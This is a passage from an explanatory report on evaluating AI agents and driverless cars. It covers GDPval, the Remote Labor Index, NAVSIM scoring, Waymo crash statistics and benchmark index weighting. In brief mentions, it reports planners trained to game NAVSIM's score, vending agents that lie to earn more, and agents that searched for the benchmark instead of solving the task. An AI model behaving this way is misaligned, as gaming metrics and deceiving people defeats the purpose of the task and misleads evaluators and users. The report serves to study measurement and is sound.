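| 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | Agent |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | Freelancer |

Whether the agent matches the freelancer depends on how the same reports are judged. If the expert prefers the report with the higher total, the agent wins four of the five comparisons and the freelancer wins one. If the client accepts only reports that score at least 7 on both accuracy and presentation, the agent has one report accepted (number 4) and the freelancer has all five accepted. On average quality, they tie, with 76 points each out of a possible 100.

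The acceptance test can also be more lenient than a comparison with a professional's work, as it was for GPT-5 on GDPval. OpenAI took tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to the professional's and asked other experts how bad it was. They rated about 29% of the outputs unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. They thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of cases, and rated most of the rest acceptable but not as good as the professional's.

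GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of the comparisons. If 29% of the losing outputs were unusable, about 18% of all its outputs were unusable, and a client might have accepted the other 82%. This estimate assumes that every output that won or tied was usable, which OpenAI didn't check. An output could beat a professional's poor work and still be unusable.

### Where the gap comes from

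In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between these two larger tests isn't due to different models. The requirement that work be acceptable probably explains little of the gap, since the experts considered most of GPT-5's losing outputs on GDPval usable. Most of it must come from the tasks and the conditions in which the agents worked.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer, averaging 29 hours of human work, compared with about 7 hours for GDPval. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and got steadily worse as tasks became longer. But length can't be the whole explanation. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law whose tasks take about two hours. Its best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%. (Its makers had revised the tasks to make them harder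 for AI.)

The kind of work also matters. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work that evaluators can look at or listen to, such as animation, architecture and product design. Models are generally worse at the latter. They also lacked some of the usual tools, such as Photoshop, which didn't run in the test environment, and the first agents had only an hour per project. The organisers later allowed much more time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Poor conditions may have lowered the first scores somewhat, but they don't explain a gap of this size.

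Both tests supply all the information needed for a task, so missing context can't explain why their scores differ, but it may help explain why models did badly at Epoch, where they had to find out for themselves what mattered. OpenAI tested the effect of context by cutting the GDPval prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. A company that asks an agent to "update the quarterly report" should expect results closer to those from the shorter prompts.

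Epoch's scores also need converting before they can be compared with the others. Fable 5.2's 82% is an average quality score, whereas GDPval's 74% and the Remote Labor Index's 16.1% are the shares of comparisons or projects that met a standard. Fable 5.2 met the standard on none of Epoch's tasks, so its converted score is 0%. But the October round had only 11 tasks, so a single pass would have added 9 percentage points.

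The judges had different reasons to reject work. GDPval's experts chose between two pieces of work that they would never have to use. The Remote Labor Index's judges imagined being a reasonable client and spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgment. Epoch judged work that it would publish or build on. Because it knew what the work was for, it could more easily recognise a misleading experiment, but it may also have rejected a chart that another company would have accepted.

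None of the three tests lets the agent revise its work after comments from the client. That lowers acceptance scores more than comparison scores, because a client can reject an output for one small fault even if it is otherwise better than the human's. In the invented example, suppose the client returns the four rejected reports and the agent raises the accuracy of reports 1, 2 and 3 to 7. The client now accepts four reports instead of one, but the agent still wins four comparisons. METR made the same point about maintainers who reject code that the agent might have fixed after a round of feedback.

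### Which human, and how good?

How hard it is to match a human depends on which human is used for comparison. GDPval's professionals needed at least four years of experience and a record of recognition or promotion. An agent that loses most comparisons with them could still benefit a company that would otherwise use a trainee. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee would. Epoch could therefore call the same work a success or a failure, depending on whom the agent would replace.

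The Remote Labor Index counts each freelancer's finished work as a success by definition. Nobody knows how many of the 240 projects a second freelancer would complete equally well, but it is probably not all of them. The freelancers also chose which past projects to submit, and they may have picked their better ones. If a second freelancer succeeded on 80% of the projects, Fable 5's 16.1% would be about a fifth of the human rate rather than a sixth. That difference matters little now, but it would matter a great deal once agents reached 70%.

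All three tests also leave out parts of the job. GDPval excludes tasks that require conversations, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find out what the client wants by asking. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even very high scores would mean that people delegate and check more of their work, not that agents could take over whole jobs.

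### Matching the measure to the deployment

GDPval is most useful to a company that will have a professional check each output. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time per task if the professional tries the model once and does the work by hand when the result isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

If a professional tries the model first and does the task by hand when the output isn't good enough, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H. M is the time the model takes, R is the time for review, H is the time the task takes by hand, and w is the chance that the output is good enough, taken to be the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. Comparing only the working times of GPT-5 and the professional would give a speed-up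 of 90 times. GPT-4o was faster than GPT-5, but its win rate was so low (12.5%) that using it would have made the professional slower.

It may be better to use the share of outputs a professional would accept in this formula, instead of the win rate. If that share were 82% for GPT-5, the expected time would fall to about 186 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2 times. As long as review took 109 minutes, even a perfect agent couldn't make the work more than about 3.7 times as fast. A company at that stage would gain more from shortening the review than from a better model.

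If nobody will check the work, the company needs to know how bad the worst outputs are, which a win rate doesn't measure. Experts called 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, which could amount to as many as 18 in every 1,000 outputs. The formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, and one wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than all the saved hours are worth.

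The Remote Labor Index is the better guide for a client who wants to hand over a whole project and get back finished work, such as a small business that needs an animation but has no animator. Trying an agent can save such a client time even if the agent's score is low. If the client could judge the result in 11.4 minutes, as the evaluators did on average, an agent that succeeded on 1% of 29-hour projects would save about 17 minutes per project on average, which is more than the checking would take. However, a real client would probably need longer to check the work because they would have no finished human version to compare it with. Successes can also be concentrated in the cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value.

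An employer that wants to hand a recurring duty to an AI agent needs a test like Epoch's, using the employer's own tasks, the context it gives new staff, and a minimum standard fixed in advance. A law firm or hospital could copy Epoch's method but couldn't rely on Epoch's scores. As METR did in its study of maintainers, the employer should also include some work by its own staff, without telling the graders which work is human, to find out how often staff meet the standard.

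## Driverless cars: combining safety, progress and comfort in one score

A driverless car has to avoid collisions, obey traffic law, reach its destination and give its passengers a comfortable ride. These objectives often conflict. For example, a car that waits for a larger gap in traffic is safer but slower. Researchers combine the objectives into a single score when they test driving software in simulation. On public roads, regulators and companies have mostly counted events such as crashes and human takeovers.

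### Scoring four seconds of driving

The benchmark NAVSIM tests a planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. *NAVSIM* (2024) explains that the planner receives sensor data recorded on a real road, the car's speed, and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight. It then plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation carries out the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

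score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N and D multiply the rest of the score, so a 0 in either makes the whole score 0. N is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if the car leaves the road. P is the car's progress, from 0 to 1, relative to an estimate of how far it could safely have gone. T is 1 unless, at some point, the car would soon hit something if it kept its speed and direction. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within comfortable limits. The formula closely follows the score used by nuPlan, an older driving simulator.

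Consider three invented drives through the same junction.

| Drive | N | D | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hasty | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Colliding | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the gates, the colliding drive would have scored 0.54, almost as much as the hasty one. With them, no change to the weights can raise its score. The cautious drive scores highest under the official weights, but the hasty drive scores higher if the weight on progress rises from 5 to above 8⅓. At a weight of 9, the hasty drive scores 0.69 and the cautious one 0.66.

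*NAVSIM* reports that setting all three weights equal didn't change the top three places in its 2024 competition. This is weak evidence that the weights don't matter. Progress and time to collision already had equal weights, so the test changed only the relative importance of comfort, and nearly every plan gets full marks for comfort. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.14% of the plans they scored failed on comfort. A better test would have doubled or halved the weight on progress.

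The gates are also less strict than they look, because the final score is an average over about 12,000 scenes. Suppose one planner never collides and scores 0.80 in every scene, while another scores zero in the 5% of scenes where it collides and 0.90 in the rest. The second planner wins with an average of 0.855, and would still win if it collided in 10% of scenes. Like the refund shop's gate on individual requests, this gate lowers an agent's average for each violation but doesn't disqualify the agent.

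The best planners now score about the same as the human drivers in the recordings, who get 94.8 out of 100. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a planner called DrivoR, and Zhu, Qu and colleagues report 94.9 for a version that searches for higher-scoring plans. But NAVSIM excludes every scene in which the human scored below 80, including any in which the human appeared to cause a collision. The humans therefore have a perfect collision record and lose points almost entirely for making less progress than the estimated maximum, so a planner that occasionally crashes can still match their score by driving further.

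### Training a planner to raise its score

The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. To test the effect of this omission, Zhu, Qu and colleagues made 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical in everything the score measures. In each pair, one plan drove against the direction of traffic, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores of the wrong-way plans and their counterparts differed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

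Omissions like this matter more when developers train planners to maximise the score. After this training, the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner improved its overall score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its score for driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its planned paths wobbled more than three times as much. Another planner, NoRD, improved on the overall score and most other measures. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve without getting worse on other measures, like the vending agents that could still earn more without lying.

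NAVSIM's second version adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and gives more weight to smooth driving and staying in lane. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that this version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. A planner can therefore briefly enter the opposite lane to pass an obstacle without losing points, if the human did the same. But the rule also excuses bad habits that the planner shares with the human.

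The broader score can change how planners compare. A new version of a planner called DiffusionDrive led its predecessor by 0.029 on the original score. When Zhu, Qu and colleagues rescored the same plans with the formula from the score's second version, the lead shrank to 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Whether the scores predict driving

Unlike a test of a single four-second plan, a closed-loop test shows how a planner handles its own mistakes, because the planner keeps making new plans from wherever its earlier ones have taken the car. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues compared the two kinds of test for 83 planners. The correlation between single-plan and closed-loop scores was 0.83, and it rose to 0.89 when they added a second stage to the single-plan test, in which the planner continues from artificial images of places it might have reached. These planners were given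 the positions of surrounding objects, so the comparison doesn't cover errors in reading camera images.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores.

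Among the components of the NAVSIM score, progress predicted the closed-loop ranking better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which was too little variation to predict the ranking well, so the difference doesn't mean that progress matters more than safety.

SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but it fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the main score.

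Training that raises a planner's score on one test can even lower it on another. Zhu, Qu and colleagues ran planners in 288 difficult closed-loop scenes before and after training them on rewards based on the score. Training raised the score of one planner, Qwen-Drive, by 0.136 when a simulated controller steered the car along the plan, as NAVSIM does. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, training lowered the score by 0.388, and the car left the road 111 times, up from 26. Both versions of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal, while two other planners improved under both conditions. A developer therefore needs to test a planner with the controller that the real car will use.

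There is less evidence from real vehicles. *Sim2Val* (2025) simulated events from a real car's road tests, each about ten seconds long, and found that measures such as the distance to the nearest vehicle correlated strongly with the road data. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that errors on recorded data predicted closed-loop driving even less well than earlier studies had suggested. Its real-world test used a small remote-controlled car. None of these studies shows that a better score means fewer crashes on public roads.

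### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test driverless cars to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The Robot Report, for example, ranked Nissan third with 208 miles, Zoox fourth with 160, and Mercedes last with roughly one.

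Companies could interpret the requirement differently. In a 2016 report, Google explained that its software often handed control to the driver when the technology had not failed, and that drivers also took over to make the ride more comfortable or help traffic flow. A company that left such events out would look better than one with the same software that reported them all. A company also ranked higher if its safety drivers were slow to intervene, which is a dangerous thing to encourage.

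Companies also chose where to drive. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 100 miles in a city centre. A company that drives 90% of its miles in the suburbs will average about 526 miles per disengagement. A company with the same software that drives 90% of its miles in the city will average about 110. The second company looks almost five times worse, although it may be learning more from its tests.

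The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against such comparisons in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), saying that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out simulations, testing in other states, and driving under the permits that companies need for commercial service. A company's most mature cars could therefore be missing from the figures.

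In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules, some of which take effect later. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". According to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies now have to report miles driven, more information about crashes, and several kinds of event:

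- System failures are malfunctions that stop the software from driving reliably and make the test driver take over. Precautionary takeovers no longer count.
- Immobilisations are cases in which a car with no driver gets stuck.
- Hard braking, as the DMV defined it in its February proposal, means slowing by at least 3 metres per second on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

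Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

Hard braking has a numerical definition, so companies have much less room to interpret it. But a car may brake hard because it detected a cyclist too late or because a child ran into the road, and both events add equally to the count. Companies still have to judge what counts as a system failure, and the choice of routes still affects every rate.

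### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Crashes are closer to what the public cares about. The best-studied company is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that caused an injury also fell significantly.

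An earlier study by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of crashes reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains that the group corrected the comparison for vehicle type, road type and underreporting.

Road type matters because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If the human average includes freeway driving and the driverless cars stay on city streets, the comparison is biased against the cars. Underreporting matters because people often don't tell the police about minor crashes. Suppose the police record two human crashes per million miles but miss a third, and driverless cars have 1.5 crashes per million miles, all reported. The cars' crash rate is 25% lower than the recorded human rate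 but 50% lower than the true one. The result therefore depends partly on how well researchers can estimate unreported crashes.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. Another study compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers, using a baseline adjusted by zip code. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

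The insurance study also compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven cars that had modern driver assistance, to test whether Waymo's did better simply because they were newer. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

Another objection is that Waymo's own researchers did much of this work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government to compare the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data from any company. Its results are consistent with the reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found. But a mix of crash types can't show how often the cars crash, so it supports only part of Waymo's case.

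### The problem of rare deaths

The hardest objection to answer is that fatal crashes are too rare to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate in the United States at about 1.1–1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.25, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a good chance of recording no deaths over tens of millions of miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of none in m hundred million miles is e^(−1.25m).

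| Miles driven | Expected deaths at the human rate | Chance of no deaths at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million (the 2025 study) | 0.7 | 49% |
| 170.7 million (Waymo's total by December 2025) | 2.1 | 12% |
| 200 million (Waymo's total by February 2026) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 240 million | 3.0 | 5% |

By the usual 5% standard, a company would need 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. If its cars caused 80% fewer, it would have about a 55% chance of driving that far without a death. If they caused only 20% fewer, it would need roughly 5.4 billion miles, or 27 times Waymo's total in February, for an even chance of meeting the same standard. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so the right figure for city streets may be different.

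Researchers can instead measure outcomes that happen more often than deaths, such as injuries and insurance claims, since a car that has far fewer injury crashes will probably have fewer fatal ones too. But deaths may have different causes from injuries. Alcohol and speeding play a large part in deaths caused by human drivers, while a driverless car can't be drunk and is unlikely to speed recklessly. However, one software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once, so it is too optimistic to assume that crashes are independent. A record of mostly ordinary crashes also provides little evidence about a fault that appears only in an unusual situation.

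Good results in four cities are also limited evidence of how well the cars would drive in snow or on unfamiliar roads. A company that expands needs to report results from new conditions separately, because millions of miles in familiar places would otherwise hide a problem in a new one.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around such a bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

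Waymo updated its software and filed a recall in December. The recall covered a defect that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it, as Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, the recall filing reported no collisions. These violations therefore added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, even though any of them could have killed a child. NAVSIM wouldn't have detected them either, because neither version of its score has a rule about school buses.

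Waymo told the regulator that every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate.

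The reports suggest that the update didn't stop every violation, but they don't show whether it reduced the rate. Suppose the cars had 10 violations in 20 million miles before the update and 15 in 60 million miles after it. Most of the violations would have come after the update, even though the rate per mile had halved. Waymo's figure has a different weakness, because a violation can go unrecorded, or be recorded without leading to a citation. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally, compared with the share that human drivers pass illegally on the same routes. Cameras on the buses could record both.

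## How evaluators choose benchmarks and combine them into rankings

Every benchmark reflects its makers' choices about what to test. NAVSIM's makers, for example, didn't include a rule about school buses. A ranking that combines several benchmarks also depends on how much weight evaluators give each one. AI developers, independent testers and companies that buy agents make these choices for different reasons.

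### How the choice is made

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) distinguishes four uses of a benchmark. A developer wants quick feedback on a model's errors. A buyer wants to know which model suits a particular job. An operator or regulator wants to know whether a system is ready for use and how likely it is to make a serious mistake. A researcher wants to know what a model can do in general. A test that meets the developer's need for an answer within the hour may give the regulator very little information.

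Developers also use scores to sell their models, which gives them a reason to choose flattering tests. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A ranking that combined those scores would not reflect the performance of any single model. Branford and Kraft also describe how OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, and the two organisations didn't disclose this until o3 came out. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had only a verbal agreement as assurance that it hadn't.

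Researchers often publish benchmarks without the information a buyer would need to judge them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for *Measuring what Matters*.

| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53% |
| Compared the results with human performance | 32% |
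| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned something that experts define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their tasks from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

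These shares are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and covers language models in general, so benchmarks for agents may be better or worse. The 16% is the most worrying figure for anyone who uses rankings, because they can't interpret a two-point lead without an estimate of how much of it could be luck.

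Companies that run agents often use no public benchmark. In the survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% relied on human evaluation. Interviews with the teams suggest that one reason is the lack of public data in regulated industries, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team gives each client its own tools and local dialogue, so no standard test fits. Such teams tend to rely instead on client feedback and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of the agent and the rest get another. A team that built an insurance agent learned about errors only later, from financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

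A company can also write its own benchmark. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes one that the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza built from 19 templates for routine jobs, such as querying a database or pulling figures from a spreadsheet file. A program fills each template with random values 30 times, so no model can have memorised the exact test, and Kamiwaza ran the whole test eight times on most models. Newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones, although they generally score higher on public benchmarks. Kamiwaza has a commercial interest in that finding, and it tested mostly open models from 2025 or earlier. But the method is easy to copy, so buyers can run their own tests instead of relying on the published results.

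### Inside one public index

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that ranked Fable 5 with its substitute answers included, publishes a widely watched ranking called the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version in use since November 2026 averages nine tests, grouped into four categories that each count for 25% of the score.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
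|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete linked tasks in business projects lasting weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows across business applications | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work through a command line | 10% |
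| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Solve hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10%) without making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions | 10% |

Three of the tests contain gates. FrontierCode has blocking criteria, AutomationBench-AA gives a task zero if the model breaks a rule about what it must leave alone, and GDP.pdf gives credit only for an answer that meets every criterion. As in NAVSIM, failing a gate lowers a model's average but doesn't disqualify the model.

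The tests also use different units. AA-Briefcase partly compares two models' work side by side, and its result is an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the test score and, at the test's official weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the test's influence on the index without changing its official weight.

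A benchmark's effect on a ranking depends on how much the models' scores differ, as well as on its weight. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. This rate is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly rather than declining to answer, out of all those it failed to get right. A 41-point improvement at a weight of 5% adds about 2.1 points to the index. Terminal-Bench, at 10%, added 1.9. AA-Briefcase had a weight of 15%, but Astra's gain of about 90 rating points added only 0.7 under the current conversion. The part of the index with the smallest weight therefore contributed the most to Astra's lead, which the list of weights alone does not show.

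### What revisions do to the ranking

The index changes often. Its January 2026 revision dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Of the ten tests left, six were gone by November and the other four had newer or refined versions.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave two main reasons for revising its index on 4 September. Models had become so good at one science test that it no longer separated them, and the firm wanted to make the index harder to game. It raised the share of the weight on tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, and then to 45% later that month. Saturation, the loss of a test's power to separate the best models, is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated.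 Age made less difference than one might expect, as 55% of benchmarks more than five years old were highly saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old.

Revisions make scores from different months incomparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 50 after the second September revision. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 in September and 57 under version 5. Comparing the 60 with the 57 would suggest that Fable 5 was the better model, although Astra led it by three points on the same tests.

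The gap between two models can also depend on the date. Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the index at launch, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Its lead was four points after the revision of 4 September and six points by 9 September. Artificial Analysis says it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent model launches. That was reasonable, but it means the timing of a revision can affect which company gets to announce a lead. Researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models avoids one of these problems by showing a separate card for each version of the index, and no score where a model hasn't been run on the current tests.

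### The same models under other weights

Enough component scores are public to recalculate the totals with other weights. Artificial Analysis gave Terminal-Bench a weight of 10% in its second September version. A marketing agency that does no technical work might drop the test, while a software company might raise its weight to 30%. Each total in the table is calculated by subtracting Terminal-Bench's contribution from the published total, rescaling the other tests in proportion, and adding Terminal-Bench back at its new weight.

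| Model | Terminal-Bench score | Official index (10%) | Marketing agency (0%) | Software company (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% | 53 | 53.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 53 | 52.3 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.0% | 51 | 51.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 47 | 47.8 | 45.4 |

Fable 5.1 and Astra are officially tied, but Fable 5.1 leads at the agency and Astra leads at the software company. The published totals are whole numbers, so rounding could explain a gap of less than a point, but Astra's lead is too large for that. Fable 5.1's lead is probably real too, because the firm lists Fable 5.1 among the models that no cheaper model matches in score. Astra costs less than half as much, so Fable 5.1 can be on that list only if its exact score is slightly higher.

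Opus 5 and Sol stay third and fourth under all three weightings. The same pattern appears in the separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance that Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes. Their weights depend on how often each ability appears in the field's real tasks, which is a better basis than weighting every category equally. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 came first in all six fields when these indexes appeared, but the order below the leading models shifted considerably from field to field. Weights therefore matter less to a buyer who wants the best model at any price than to one choosing among cheaper models.

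The choice of weights can also decide whether a new model counts as an improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. By accuracy alone, the newer model is better. The Intelligence Index counts accuracy twice as heavily as avoiding false answers, which puts the older model ahead by 1.8 points on this test. With this kind of weighting, Fable 5.1 leads only if accuracy gets more than five sixths of the weight. The formula Artificial Analysis uses for the test's own leaderboard puts the two models level. On this evidence, a law firm that would rather have no answer than a false one should prefer Fable 5.

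Evaluators also choose whether to give partial credit. On AutomationBench-AA, the index uses the average share of objectives completed. By this measure, Artificial Analysis compares Astra's 68.5% with 66.7% for Grok 4.6 and 62.2% for GLM-5.3. For workflows completed in full without breaking a rule, it compares Astra's 41.6% with 32.1% for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Opus 5. The second measure, on which the runners-up seem to be different, is more useful to a company that has to redo any unfinished workflow.

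The tables above give no margins of error for these totals. Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval with each score on its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These intervals help readers see that a half-point lead may not be real, though they don't show which weights are right.

### Accuracy against cost

An agent can often raise its accuracy by spending more, for example by attempting the task several times and keeping the best answer. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton argued that ranking agents by accuracy alone therefore rewards spending. They compared elaborate published agents with simple ones on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. One simple agent tried again whenever its code failed the example tests included with the problem. The simple agents did about as well as the elaborate ones and cost much less. Among agents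 of similar accuracy, costs differed by almost a hundredfold. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) cites their paper as a reason to measure computation.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against cost. The Pareto-optimal agents form the frontier of the plot, and a buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost can ignore the rest. For example, Artificial Analysis gives both GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra a score of 42, but an average task costs $0.25 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $1.40 with Terra, so such a buyer has no reason to consider Terra. Ruling out agents this way doesn't require deciding how much a point of accuracy is worth.

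The Princeton group applied the idea on a large scale in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its 2025 paper reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Paying for more reasoning effort did not raise a model's accuracy in most comparisons. The team also used language models to read the records of the runs and found faults that a plot of accuracy and cost would not show. Some agents had searched the web for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task, and some had used the wrong credit card when booking flights.

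The finding about reasoning effort may not hold for newer models. Artificial Analysis places all five of Astra's effort settings on its frontier, from $0.82 a task at the lowest to $3.26 at the highest, so each more expensive setting must also have scored higher. The two results come from different tests and different models, so a buyer should try several settings on its own tasks.

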